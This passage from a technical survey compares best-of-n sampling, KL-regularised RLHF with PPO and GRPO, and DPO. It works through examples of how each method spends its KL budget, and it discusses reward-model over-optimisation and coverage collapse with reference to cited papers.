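Zhang and Ranganath (2025) relate the two objectives in *Preference learning made easy*. Under Bradley-Terry, the log-odds that a person prefers response A to response B equal r_A − r_B. Averaged over draws of B from any fixed policy, this is r_A minus a constant. Maximising expected reward is therefore the same as maximising the average log-odds of winning, whereas Gui and colleagues maximise the average probability of winning. Raising a response's chance of winning from 95% to 98% adds about 1 to the log-odds, as much as raising it from 50% to 73%, but adds only three points to the win rate. The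 tilted policy for the original reward therefore puts much more probability on extreme scores, even though they hardly affect the win rate.

Zhang and Ranganath also prove that, under Bradley-Terry, the two objectives have the same solution without a KL penalty, which is always to give the best response. The solutions differ only when a limited KL budget forces a choice between many modest improvements and a few very large ones. Gui and colleagues accept that win rate is the wrong measure where a narrow win and a large win should count differently. Whether best-of-n and RLHF produce the same policy depends on the reward RLHF actually optimises, so the distances for normal rewards are more relevant here.

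### When the two policies coincide exactly

For some reward distributions, best-of-n and the tilted policy are identical. Setting their multipliers proportional to each other means that u^(n−1) must be proportional to exp(λ × r), and solving for the reward gives

r = b + ((n − 1)/λ) × log u

where b is the highest possible reward. Balasundaram and Rameshwar prove that this is the only case in which the policies are equal, provided that n is at least 2 and no two responses tie. In other words, the reward has a ceiling, and the amounts by which π0's responses fall short of it follow an exponential distribution. If the average shortfall is 1, half of the responses score within 0.69 of the ceiling and one in twenty scores more than 3 below it. The same distribution works for every n, with λ = n − 1.

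A normal distribution can't satisfy this condition because it has no upper bound. Strictly, no real language model can satisfy it either, because the condition requires a continuous range of responses, but the error from having finitely many is tiny. For d equally likely responses with rewards of this form, Balasundaram and Rameshwar show that the distance is roughly n / (8(n − 2)d²) nats when n is at least 4. With n = 10 and 100 responses, this is 0.000016 nats.

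The exact condition may also explain a numerical result that Yang and colleagues call striking. They generated random base policies and rewards over more than 1,000 possible outputs, and best-of-n stayed within 0.01 nats of the tilted policy for every n up to 1,000. With fewer than ten outputs, the distance could be larger but stayed under 0.5 nats. Their reward is the logarithm of a probability from a second random distribution. If they created that distribution by rescaling uniform random numbers, the rewards would almost exactly follow the exponential shape with a ceiling that the condition requires. The close agreement would then come from how they generated the rewards, and we shouldn't expect it from a trained reward model.

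### Long responses

Yang and colleagues also proved an equivalence for long responses that doesn't depend on a special reward distribution. They use a simple model of text in which π0 draws each of m tokens independently from one fixed distribution, and no token's probability is vanishingly small. The reward of a response is the sum of its tokens' rewards. The KL budget is δ nats per token, or mδ in total, and n = exp(mδ), so n grows exponentially with response length. As m grows, the KL of best-of-n from the tilted policy, divided by m, goes to zero.

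The proof is based on how often each token appears in a response. The highest-scoring of exp(mδ) draws almost certainly contains the tokens in nearly the same proportions as a sample from the tilted policy. Best-of-n and the tilted policy therefore have almost the same reward per token, which by the closeness lemma implies that the two policies are close.

Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend the theorem to text in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones. They assume that any context can eventually lead to any other, that the text doesn't fall into a fixed cycle, and that the reward is a sum of terms that each depend on two neighbouring contexts. With n = exp(mδ), the distance per token again goes to zero.

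There are three reasons why these theorems imply less about real systems than they may seem to.

1. The number of draws is unrealistic for long answers. At 0.1 nats per token, a 100-token answer requires about 22,000 draws, and a 300-token answer requires about 10 trillion.
2. Real reward models score whole responses, and their scores needn't break down into local terms. A single "not" near the end can turn a correct answer into a wrong one, however good the other tokens are.
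3. The theorems limit the distance per token, while the policies that people sample from are distributions over whole responses.

In the normal example, the distance between best-of-n and the tilted policy falls from 18% of the KL budget at n = 4 to 11% at n = 1,000, but in absolute terms it rises from 0.11 nats to 0.67. As n grows further, the distance goes to zero as a share of the budget but keeps growing in nats, roughly as half the logarithm of the budget. This is the situation in the theorem if the reward is a sum of many independent normal terms, one per token. The two policies then become equivalent per token, even though the distance between their distributions over responses grows.

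Yang and colleagues give an example of how whole responses can differ between best-of-n and the tilted policy. Their model has three tokens and writes responses of length two. The best token has a probability of 20%, so π0 writes it twice in a row 4% of the time. Under best-of-2, each position contains this token 33.4% of the time. If the positions were independent, both would contain it 11.2% of the time, but the actual figure is 7.8%. Best-of-2 makes the tokens depend on each other because a response with one excellent token can often win without a second, whereas the tilted policy keeps them independent.

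Low rewards become unlikely much faster under best-of-n than under the tilted policy, which contradicts Yang and colleagues' conjecture that even the rare outcomes of the two policies become exponentially unlikely at the same rate. If a threshold is set slightly below best-of-n's typical reward per token, the expected number of the exp(mδ) draws above it grows exponentially with m, so the probability that none reaches it shrinks like exp(−exp(mη)) for some positive η. The tilted policy's tokens are independent, and its probability of an equally low average shrinks only like exp(−mη′). The difference already appears at n = 64 in the table of reward bands, where best-of-n almost never scores below 1 and the tilted policy does 6.4% of the time.

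### Soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n, a small change to the selection rule, approaches the tilted policy without any of these assumptions about text. It draws n responses from π0 and picks one with probability proportional to exp(λ × r). *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) analyses its limiting cases. At λ = 0 every draw is equally likely to be picked, so the result is π0. As λ grows with n fixed, the method approaches ordinary best-of-n, and as n grows with λ fixed, it approaches the tilted policy. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the KL of soft best-of-n from π0 is at most log(n / (1 + (n − 1) × exp(−λR))).

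Soft best-of-n also belongs to the common class, and it too can make a response at most n times as likely. In the example with normal rewards, the tilted policy at 3.17 nats makes a response at 4 standard deviations almost 1,000 times as likely. Soft best-of-n would need well over 1,000 draws to reproduce that policy, including this multiplier.

Aminian and colleagues tested soft best-of-n with a 1-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model on prompts from a safety dataset, using another language model to judge true quality. When a weak reward model selected the responses, the quality of ordinary best-of-n fell at large n, and soft best-of-n reduced the fall. A developer who wants the tilted policy can use soft best-of-n to get closer to it at inference time, whereas increasing n in ordinary best-of-n produces a different series of policies.

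### Pass/fail rewards

With pass/fail rewards, policies in the common class can differ on a single prompt only in their overall success rate. A non-decreasing function of the reward takes only two values, one for correct answers and one for wrong ones, so the correct answers keep their odds relative to each other, and so do the wrong ones.

If π0 succeeds with probability p and the aligned policy with probability s, the KL is

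s × log(s/p) + (1 − s) × log((1 − s)/(1 − p)).

The KL rises steadily as the success rate s increases from p to 1. Two policies in the class with the same KL on a prompt therefore have the same success rate, so they are the same policy. At equal KL, best-of-n (with ties broken at random), soft best-of-n and the tilted policy are all identical.

Using the standard formula for the KL of best-of-n hides this agreement. Suppose that π0 solves a problem 20% of the time. Best-of-4 fails only if all four attempts fail, so its success rate is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59.0%. The true KL is 0.365 nats, while the formula gives 0.636. The standard formula for the win rate also overestimates, giving 80% when the true figure is 69.5%, counting ties as half a win.

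The error can make equally good methods look different. A tilted policy with a true KL of 0.636 nats solves this problem 72% of the time. On a plot that uses the formula for best-of-n and a measured KL for RLHF, RLHF would appear to be 13 points better at the same budget, even though both methods lie on the same curve. At larger n the formula gives impossible values. No policy in the class can have a KL above log 5, or 1.61 nats, on this problem, but the formula exceeds that limit at n = 13 and keeps rising.

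These errors would occur even if π0 wrote a different solution every time, because the formula's derivation assumes that no two responses have the same reward. When many responses tie, the low probability of each response is therefore not enough to justify the formula.

### How each method divides KL across prompts

So far the comparison has matched KL on each prompt separately, but experiments match the average KL over many prompts. As the previous section explained, best-of-n with a fixed n has nearly the same KL on every prompt unless responses often tie or repeat, while the KL of RLHF with a single λ varies more from prompt to prompt.

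The policy with the highest win rate also has the same KL on every prompt, because reward percentiles are uniformly distributed on every prompt. By contrast, if a prompt's rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, tilting by reward with a fixed λ gives a KL of λ²σ²/2 nats, so doubling σ quadruples the KL.

Faria and Smith express the difference in terms of the KL penalty. They matched the most likely reward under best-of-n to the most likely reward under a tilted policy, assuming normal rewards and a large n. The matching penalty coefficient β is proportional to σ, so best-of-n acts roughly like RLHF with a separate penalty for each prompt and a stronger penalty where rewards vary more. At n = 64, their formula gives λ = 1/β = 2.2/σ. Matching the KL exactly instead gives 2.5/σ, with the same dependence on σ.

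To see how much this matters, take three prompts on which rewards are normal with standard deviations of 0.5, 1 and 2. Compare best-of-64 with a policy that uses one λ for all three and has the same average KL:

| Reward spread | KL, best-of-64 | KL, single λ | Win rate, best-of-64 | Win rate, single λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.17 nats | 0.45 nats | 98.5% | 75.0% |
| 1 | 3.17 nats | 1.81 nats | 98.5% | 91.1% |
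| 2 | 3.17 nats | 7.26 nats | 98.5% | 99.6% |
| Average | 3.17 nats | 3.17 nats | 98.5% | 88.6% |

Best-of-64 looks clearly better by win rate, but the single λ is better by average reward, with a gain of 3.33 against 2.73. A policy that tilts each prompt separately, using 3.17 nats on each, gains 2.94, so better use of a fixed budget per prompt adds 0.21 and moving KL between prompts adds another 0.39. In this example, the division of KL across prompts accounts for more of the reward gap than the shape of the tails does.

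Which division of KL across prompts is better depends on why the spread of rewards differs between prompts. If the spread is small because π0's answers are all about equally good, best-of-64 still uses 3.17 nats to select among differences that may be mostly noise in the reward model, while RLHF barely changes the policy on that prompt. But if the reward model just gives a narrower range of scores on some topics, RLHF with a single λ changes the policy too little on those topics.

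The same split between prompts appears on pass/fail tasks, although the methods agree on each prompt at equal KL. On the problem that π0 solves 20% of the time, a tilted policy with λ = 1.75 is the same policy as best-of-4. With the same settings on a problem that π0 solves 80% of the time, best-of-4 uses 0.21 nats and fails 0.2% of the time, while the tilted policy uses 0.11 nats and fails 4.2% of the time. On a problem that π0 solves only 1% of the time, best-of-4 succeeds 3.9% of the time and the tilted policy 5.5%. Best-of-n is thus much more reliable on problems that π0 can usually solve, while a fixed λ is slightly better on problems it almost never solves.

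## Policy-gradient RLHF and how it spends KL

Unlike best-of-n, RLHF produces a policy that depends on how training went. The optimiser approaches the tilted policy through many noisy updates to shared weights, which can increase KL without raising the reward.

### One PPO update

PPO trains in rounds. In each round, the current policy, π_old, generates responses to a batch of prompts. Each response's reward is the reward model's score minus the KL penalty, β × log(π_old(y) / π0(y)). With β = 0.1, a response that scores 2 and is 20 times as likely under π_old as under π0 gets a reward of about 1.7. In practice, the code subtracts the penalty token by token and adds the reward model's score at the last token.

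A second network, the value function, predicts the penalised score still to come from each partial response. A token's advantage, A, is the amount by which the result exceeded that prediction. The optimiser then changes the weights to raise the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lower that of tokens with negative ones. For each token, it maximises the smaller of

ρ × A and clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A

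where ρ is the token's new probability divided by its probability under π_old, and clip keeps ρ within the stated range. With ε = 0.2, raising a good token's probability by more than 20% brings no further benefit. After a few passes over the batch, the code discards it and starts a new round. Clipping limits how far the policy moves in one round, while the β term limits how far it moves from π0 in total.

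Suppose that training has settled and every response still has some probability. No response can have an above-average penalised score, because the next update would make it more likely. The penalised score, r(y) − β × log(π(y) / π0(y)), must therefore be the same for every response, and solving for π gives the tilted policy with λ = 1/β. In the three-answer model with β = 0.286, the rewards of 0.15, 0.60 and 0.95 all become 0.60 once the penalty is subtracted.

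### Early stopping and the KL penalty in the ideal case

A developer can limit KL by penalising it or by stopping training early. In an idealised setting, both give the same policy.

Imagine a policy stored as a table, with one adjustable number (a logit) for each response, and with probabilities proportional to exp(logit). An ordinary gradient step changes the logit of y by α × π(y) × (r(y) − R(π)), where α is the learning rate and R(π) is the average reward. A natural-gradient step measures the size of a change by the KL between the old and new policies, which cancels the factor π(y). Every logit then rises by η × r(y), apart from a shared constant, so

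π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) × exp(η × r(y)).

After t steps, the policy is π0 tilted with λ = ηt. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) obtains the same sequence of policies by exactly solving a series of KL-penalised problems, each anchored to the latest policy instead of π0.

Adding a penalty towards π0 changes only how fast the policy moves. The policy is still tilted after each step, and its λ changes by η × (1 − βλ). With η = 0.5 and β = 0.1, λ goes from 0 to 0.5, 0.98 and 1.43, and approaches 10. Without the penalty, it goes from 0 to 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and keeps rising. Both runs follow the same curve of policies, so stopping the unpenalised run at a given KL yields the same policy that a penalised run has at that KL.

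If rewards are normally distributed, the KL is proportional to λ², so in an unpenalised run it should grow with the square of the number of steps. Gao and colleagues saw roughly this growth in PPO. This only weakly supports the idealised picture, because any steady movement in one direction makes KL grow quadratically at first.

### Why real training leaves the tilted family

PPO builds on the ordinary gradient, which favours responses that are already common. In the three-answer model, the first ordinary step with α = 1 changes the logits of the poor, fair and good answers by −0.105, +0.060 and +0.045. The fair answer has a lower reward than the good one but gains more because π0 gives it six times as often. When small steps of this kind reach a KL of 0.12 nats, the policy gives the three answers about 10%, 72% and 18% of the time. The tilted policy at the same KL gives them 13%, 65% and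 22% of the time, and its win rate is only half a point higher.

A neural network also has no separate logit for each response, so an update that shortens one summary changes the answers to other prompts too. There may be no setting of the weights that reproduces the tilted policy exactly.

Sampling also adds random error to every update, because each batch contains only a few of the possible responses. If these errors are independent, the KL they add is proportional to the number of steps times the square of the step size. Halving the step size and doubling the number of steps therefore reaches the same λ but halves the KL from noise. As a result, two PPO runs with the same reward and penalty can differ just because their learning rates differ.

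Some of the KL may buy no reward at all. For a single prompt, the KL from π0 splits exactly into two parts:

- the KL between the distributions of scores under π and π0
- the average KL between π and π0 among responses that have the same score.

The second part is zero for best-of-n and for the tilted policy, since both preserve the relative probabilities of responses with equal scores, but it can be positive for a trained network. Suppose π0 opens 5% of its answers with "Certainly", a few batches happen to reinforce the habit, and the trained model ends up opening every answer that way. If the word has no effect on the score, the change adds log 20, or 3.0 nats, to the second part, which is nearly as much as the total KL of best-of-64.

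### PPO against best-of-n

The best-known measurement of how PPO uses KL is still the 2022 experiment by Gao and colleagues, which used a 6-billion-parameter gold reward model and smaller proxy reward models. The main policy was a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model that was first fine-tuned on human demonstrations. These models are small and old, but few later experiments have varied so much in one setup.

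They optimised each proxy with both PPO and best-of-n and fitted a curve to the gold reward. Both laws use d, the square root of the KL from π0 in nats:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d × (α − β × d)
- PPO: R(d) = d × (α − β × log d)

Here R is the gain in gold reward over π0, and α and β are fitted constants that differ between the methods (this β is unrelated to the KL penalty). Roughly, α describes the early gains and β the later damage from over-optimisation. The damage was smaller with larger proxies. For PPO, a single α fitted every proxy size, so only β had to change.

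Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n law using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it predicted their later results well up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. They say the PPO law probably doesn't hold near the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

The laws also imply that the best-of-n curve returns to zero gain at twice the d of its peak (four times the KL), while the PPO curve does so at e times the d of its peak (7.4 times the KL). If PPO wasted a fixed share of its KL, its law would have the same form as best-of-n's with different constants. The logarithm in PPO's law suggests instead that its efficiency changes during training.

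PPO needed far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the gold reward and to over-optimise. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against the proxy reward instead of KL, as one would expect if a large part of PPO's extra KL came from changes that don't affect the reward models' scores. At first PPO needed a higher proxy score than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, but its gold score later peaked higher, despite its inefficient use of KL. So the two methods produced somewhat different responses even at equal proxy reward.

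A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than the smaller one because it started from a better position, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL. Within one method, KL was therefore a fairly reliable guide to when over-optimisation would begin, though it was a poor guide across methods.

A larger experiment supports the view that the unusual scaling law is specific to PPO. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 preference pairs. They optimised with best-of-n and by tilting the policy directly, without PPO. With both methods, which stay close to the frontier, the gold gain scaled roughly as the square root of either the KL budget or the logarithm of the number of preference pairs, whichever was smaller.

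### Would a KL penalty have changed the result?

The PPO runs in this comparison had no KL penalty, so Gao and colleagues may have tested a version of RLHF that few people use. Lambert's textbook describes a KL penalty as part of most RLHF implementations as of 2026.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" tested KL penalties separately, using a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL but left the gold reward unchanged, so its effect on the gold reward was equivalent to stopping training early.

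The objection is therefore partly right. By the closeness lemma, a policy with higher proxy reward at the same KL is closer to the tilted policy, so unpenalised runs exaggerate how far PPO must end up from its target. But their plots show that penalised PPO still uses more KL than best-of-n to reach a given proxy score, and the penalty brought no measurable benefit in gold reward.

This result also contradicts the idealised argument, because if early stopping and the penalty led to the same policy, the proxy rewards would match too. In an online discussion of the paper, one reader pointed out that the two procedures must have learned different policies that the gold model happened to score alike. Another asked for the KL between the two policies, which would have tested convergence directly, but leogao, the paper's first author, didn't have it. He guessed that penalised runs take many more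 steps to reach the same KL and that the extra steps "do something weird". He also warned that the result was sensitive to hyperparameters, so it is weak evidence about penalties in general.

The choice between a penalty and early stopping matters more now that some developers drop the penalty. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) mention work that does so to encourage exploration and save memory. In their test on predicting the inputs and outputs of code, the run without a penalty performed best. But when they trained on responses from outdated versions of the policy, which is common in large asynchronous systems, a correctly applied penalty made training more stable. Without a penalty, no chosen coefficient helps determine the final KL, so a comparison at equal budgets has to measure the KL of each checkpoint.

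### Penalties that aim at a different policy

Two implementations that both penalise KL may optimise different objectives. PPO normally subtracts the sampled log-ratio from the reward, which gives the correct gradient on average. GRPO usually adds a KL estimate to the loss and differentiates it, which omits the part of the gradient that comes from how the weights affect which responses the model samples.

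With the plain log-ratio, the part that remains averages to zero, so the supposed penalty only adds noise. GRPO instead uses the estimator that is designed never to give a negative value. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* shows that, for a single choice, differentiating this estimator penalises forward KL. The optimum is then

π(y) = β × π0(y) / (c − r(y))

where c is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. This policy differs from the tilted one even with perfect training. Here are the two in the three-answer model, with the coefficients set so that both use 0.315 nats:

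| Penalty | Poor | Fair | Good | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL (tilted policy) | 6.2% | 59.9% | 33.9% | 69.1% |
| Forward KL | 12.2% | 49.1% | 38.7% | 68.0% |

Forward KL heavily penalizes dropping any answer that π0 gives often, so the second policy keeps twice as many poor answers. The effect is less clear-cut for text with many tokens, because GRPO applies the formula to each token in contexts that the trained model has generated. The resulting gradient isn't the gradient of any standard divergence over whole responses.

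Shah and colleagues compared the options by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition maths. Differentiating the plain log-ratio sometimes made training unstable. Subtracting the nonnegative estimator from the reward caused partial or complete collapse at every coefficient they tried. GRPO's version was stable but scored lower than the correct version. For Qwen with a coefficient of 0.05, the correct version's average relative advantage was 6% on maths and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology. For Llama, the advantage was 16% on maths and 4% on the science subjects.

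These runs matched the penalty coefficient, not the final KL, so some of the difference may come from how far each model moved from the base model. Mathematically, though, two developers can use the same reward, base model and KL budget and still train towards different policies because one line of code differs.

### Coverage collapse and reference resets

The fixed-point argument for PPO depends on every response keeping some probability. Huang and colleagues study what they call coverage collapse, in which training reduces the probability of the best responses to nearly zero. Coverage here means how likely the policy itself is to produce a best response.

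Suppose, for example, that π0 gives a bad answer 10% of the time, a decent one 80% and the best one 10%, with rewards of 0, 0.9 and 1. One ordinary gradient step with α = 1 raises the average reward from 0.82 to 0.83, but the best answer drops to 9.7% because its logit rises less than that of the far more common decent answer. As the best answer gets rarer, its logit moves even more slowly.

Huang and colleagues prove that this can become extreme. They construct a problem in which π0 gives a best answer at least one time in six, and they train a table of logits with exact gradients, which rules out noise and shared weights as causes. The number of steps needed to get within ε of the maximum reward grows exponentially in 1/√ε. Before then, the probability of the best answer falls almost to zero while the average reward keeps rising. Best-of-n would find it within a fixed number of draws.

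A KL penalty towards π0 doesn't prevent the collapse. The penalty has to be weak to allow a nearly perfect reward, so it only resists the collapse strongly once the best answer's probability is almost zero. *ARMOR* (2026) reports a related problem in reasoning models, where KL-penalised training narrowed the policy to a few shortcuts while forward KL rose sharply. If π0 has many equally likely correct solutions, abandoning nine tenths of them adds only log 10, or 2.3 nats, to the penalised KL.

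The theorem covers a constructed worst case and the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, and it doesn't show how often language models get stuck like this. Still, it gives a reason to expect PPO to differ from best-of-n in more than efficiency. During a collapse, PPO makes the best responses rarer than under π0, whereas best-of-n and the tilted policy make them more common.

Huang and colleagues analyse a remedy that periodically resets the reference policy to the latest policy. Each round can then use a strong penalty, which keeps the policy close to where the round began and makes the round easier to solve, while the gains add up over many rounds. For a simplified version of PPO on models with fixed features, they prove that the number of steps grows only polynomially, roughly as 1/ε³. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) uses resets because, as training continued, the penalty came to dominate the loss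 and the policy almost stopped changing.

If each round is solved exactly, k rounds with resets and coefficient β give π0 tilted with coefficient β/k, which is the same policy as one round with that weaker penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested this equivalence and found that it held for the proxy reward, but that the true (gold) reward was significantly higher with resets. As with early stopping in 2022, two procedures with the same ideal solution produced different policies, but this time the difference was visible in the gold reward.

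Resets also make it easy to misread a KL budget. After a reset, the penalty measures distance from the new reference, so the logged KL may be small even when the model has moved far from π0.

### Two online algorithms on the same frontier

*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* found a closer match between two RL algorithms, with its algorithm, KLQ, following nearly the same reward-KL curve as PPO. KLQ treats the log-ratio between the policy and π0 as part of a prediction of future reward, and fits that prediction by squared error instead of using a clipped objective. Its idealised updates are still equivalent to those of a modified PPO that replaces clipping with a penalty on KL divergence from the previous policy.

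In experiments on models with about 1 billion parameters, GPT-4o mini preferred KLQ's responses to PPO's at every penalty coefficient tested, on both summarisation and dialogue. The two algorithms therefore probably learned policies that differed in ways their reward models didn't score. This evidence is weak because each comparison used only 32 prompts, with the responses shown in both orders, and matched the penalty coefficient instead of the measured KL. Estimating the KL between the two trained policies directly would have been more informative, and would have required only sampling responses from one model and computing their probabilities under the other.

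## When DPO matches RLHF and when it does not

PPO can miss the tilted policy because its updates are noisy and favour responses that are already common. DPO instead uses supervised learning on a fixed set of preference pairs, with a loss derived from the formula for the tilted policy. In theory, DPO therefore reaches the same policy as an ideal RLHF run, but in practice the result depends heavily on which responses the pairs contain.

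### Deriving the DPO loss

With λ = 1/β, the tilted policy that RLHF aims at is

π(y) = π0(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z.

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β × log(π(y) / π0(y)) + β × log Z.

A policy's log-ratios therefore determine the reward for which it is the tilted policy, up to a constant. Nobody can compute Z exactly, but the Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z cancels. If a person preferred response A to response B, the policy's predicted probability of that label is 1 / (1 + exp(−m)), where

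m = β × [log(π(A) / π0(A)) − log(π(B) / π0(B))]

is the margin. The DPO loss is minus the logarithm of this probability, averaged over all pairs.

In the three-answer model, the poor, fair and good answers have rewards of 0.15, 0.60 and 0.95, so people prefer fair to poor 61% of the time and good to fair 59% of the time. Given enough labels at these rates, the loss is lowest when the two margins are 0.45 and 0.35. With β = 0.286, the only policy with those margins is the tilted policy at 0.315 nats, which gives the poor, fair and good answers 6.2%, 59.9% and 33.9% of the time.

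DPO is sure to find the tilted policy for people's true reward if

- their preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model
- the network can represent the tilted policy
- there are enough labels for the observed preference rates to match the true ones
- comparisons link every response the policy could give, directly or through a chain of other responses.

RLHF needs much the same conditions, since its reward model learns from the same labels with the same logistic loss. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that DPO and RLHF have the same set of optimal policies for a dataset of any size. The theorem assumes that optimisation is exact, that the reward models and policies can express the same rewards, and that the policy network can represent the optimum.

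RLHF and DPO can therefore still produce the same policy when the Bradley-Terry model fails. Suppose that 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 60% prefer C to A, which can happen when a dataset pools people with different tastes. No reward fits all three rates, and the best-fitting reward gives A, B and C the same score. Both methods would then leave π0 unchanged.

Sharing a set of optimal policies guarantees the same policy only if the set has one member. With incomplete data it usually has many.

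### Responses missing from the data

Suppose nobody compares the good answer in the three-answer model with anything. The labels still fix the odds of fair against poor at 9.7 to 1, but they contain no information about the good answer. All these policies have exactly the same DPO loss:

| Poor | Fair | Good | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.4% | 90.6% | 0% | 0.26 nats |
| 8.4% | 81.6% | 10% | 0.14 nats |
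| 6.2% | 59.9% | 33.9% | 0.32 nats |
| 0.9% | 9.1% | 90% | 1.77 nats |

The missing answer is good in this example, but the loss would be the same if it were dangerous. Rafailov and colleagues proved that DPO and similar losses can have infinitely many minimisers that assign probability to responses outside the data. Matching the KL doesn't determine which one training reaches. With two missing answers, for example, policies can divide probability between them differently and still have the same KL.

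A reward model has no information about the missing answer either, so RLHF can also overrate it. But developers commonly clip or normalise reward scores, which limits how far this error can move the policy. If scores must lie between 0 and 1, RLHF with the same β gives the good answer between 0.5% and 51% of the time, and its KL is at most 0.61 nats. DPO can reach 100%, at a KL of 2.3 nats.

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this difference. If all scores lie between −R and R, the KL of the RLHF policy is at most 2R/β, because at any higher KL the penalty would outweigh the largest possible gain in reward. The KL of a DPO policy can be infinite. The proof uses three responses, and π0 gives only two of them. Suppose π0 gives each of those two half the time, and the tilted policy gives them 60% and 40% of the time. A DPO policy that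 gives them 57.1% and 38.0% of the time keeps the same odds and so has the same loss, but it gives the remaining 4.9% to a response that π0 never gives, which makes its KL infinite.

Real language models give every response some probability, so the KL stays finite, but it can still increase a lot. If π0 gives the third response once in a million answers, the KL rises from 0.02 to 0.50 nats with no change in the loss.

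DPO needs a condition that Song and colleagues call global coverage, which requires a constant C such that no policy can make any response more than C times as likely as it is under π0. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, at least one 53-token summary must have a probability below 10⁻²⁴⁹ under π0, so C would have to exceed 10²⁴⁹. RLHF needs such a limit only for policies within its KL bound, a condition called local coverage. Song and colleagues point out that even a policy with limited KL can make a rare response exponentially more likely, so the constant for RLHF may be large too. RLHF has the stronger guarantee because its condition is weaker, but the theorem doesn't show how far DPO models drift in practice.

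*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu et al., 2024) reports the drift in a small network with eight prompts and eight possible responses. The preference pairs covered only some of the responses to each prompt. DPO raised the probability of one missing response from 0.11 to 0.23, although nothing in the data favoured it. The reward model also overrated some missing responses, but the KL penalty kept PPO from moving towards them. PPO applies its penalty to whatever the current model writes, whereas the DPO loss involves only responses in the dataset.

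Moving probability to unseen responses can also be correct. Song and colleagues give an example with three equally likely responses whose features are evenly spaced along a line. If people prefer the middle response to the first, a linear model fitted to that preference ranks the third higher still. When it makes the middle response e (about 2.7) times as likely as the first, it also makes the third e times as likely as the middle one. The probabilities become 9%, 24% and 67%, so both responses in the data become less likely. A linear reward model with the same features would extrapolate in the same way, so DPO and RLHF would agree even though the data doesn't include the third response.

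### Too few labels, and other losses

If the preferred response wins 73% of comparisons, the DPO loss is lowest at a margin of 1. But most datasets have only one label per pair, which makes the preference look unanimous, so the loss keeps falling however large the margin gets. A reward model trained on these labels has the same problem, but developers stop its training while the scores are still moderate. The KL penalty then limits how far the policy moves in response to those scores. DPO has no separate policy stage where such a limit could be applied.

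Other losses treat the margin differently. Rafailov and colleagues place DPO in a family with IPO, whose loss for each pair is (m − 1)², and SLiC, whose loss is 1 − m or zero, whichever is larger. For a single pair with unlimited labels, the best margin under each loss is:

| Share of people who prefer the response | DPO | IPO | SLiC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 1.0 | 0.46 | 1 |
| 95% | 2.9 | 0.90 | 1 |
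| 100% | no limit | 1 | 1 or more |

IPO limits how far a unanimous preference label can move the policy, while SLiC is mostly insensitive to preference strength. DPO, IPO and SLiC have different target policies even with perfect data, and rescaling β can't remove the difference. If IPO's pairs are drawn independently from π0 and cover every response, its target is π0 tilted by each response's probability of beating a sample from π0. When reward gaps are large, this target is close to the win-rate optimum that best-of-n nearly reaches, whereas the RLHF target puts more weight on extreme scores.

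### When the base policy favours the rejected response

Suppose π0 writes a rejected response 20 times as often as the preferred one, the preferred response's reward is higher by 1, and β is 0.5. The RLHF optimum multiplies the odds of the preferred response by exp(2), or about 7.4, so it still writes the rejected one 2.7 times as often. According to *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, the DPO derivation implicitly assumes that the RLHF optimum ranks the two responses as people do, and such cases violate that assumption. DPO can then produce a policy that improves on π0 but still favours rejected responses.

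The algebra of the derivation doesn't need this assumption, though. If 73% of labels favour the better response, as Bradley-Terry predicts for a reward gap of 1, the DPO loss is lowest at a margin of 1, which gives the same odds as the RLHF optimum. The paper accepts that the RLHF optimum favours the rejected response here, and calls this the optimal trade-off between reward and KL. Its claim that the methods diverge depends on treating each label as certain while RLHF uses the true, finite reward gap. In that case they diverge whichever response π0 favours. So the condition describes when the target that DPO and RLHF share ranks the responses the way people want.

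The condition also fails for harmless reasons. If each token lowers an answer's log-probability by about one nat, a preferred answer that is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one is about e¹⁰⁰ times less likely. No plausible reward gap would reverse that, and none needs to, because the model can spread its probability over many different long answers.

The paper's point about slow training is more useful. DPO weights each pair by the probability the model gives to the wrong label, which starts at 50% and falls as the margin grows. In the first example, the weight is 18% by the time the two responses are equally likely. For the pair that differs by 100 tokens, with β = 0.1, the weight would be below 0.005% at that point, so training would almost stop long before the preferred response became the more likely one.

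The proposed remedy, Constrained Preference Optimization, adds a constraint that pushes the preferred response above the rejected one. Where the constraint changes the solution, the target policy differs from the tilted one by design, so this version of DPO shouldn't converge with RLHF at equal KL.

### Limited models and simple rewards

The theorem from Swamy and colleagues assumes that the reward model and the policy can express the same rewards. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024) studies what happens when they can't, using models in which rewards and log-probabilities are linear in a set of features. RLHF's error depends on the number of reward features and DPO's on the number of policy features, so RLHF does better with limited data if there are fewer reward features. But if no reward model in the class fits people's preferences, more data can't bring RLHF's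 error to zero, while DPO can still reach zero error with a suitable β.

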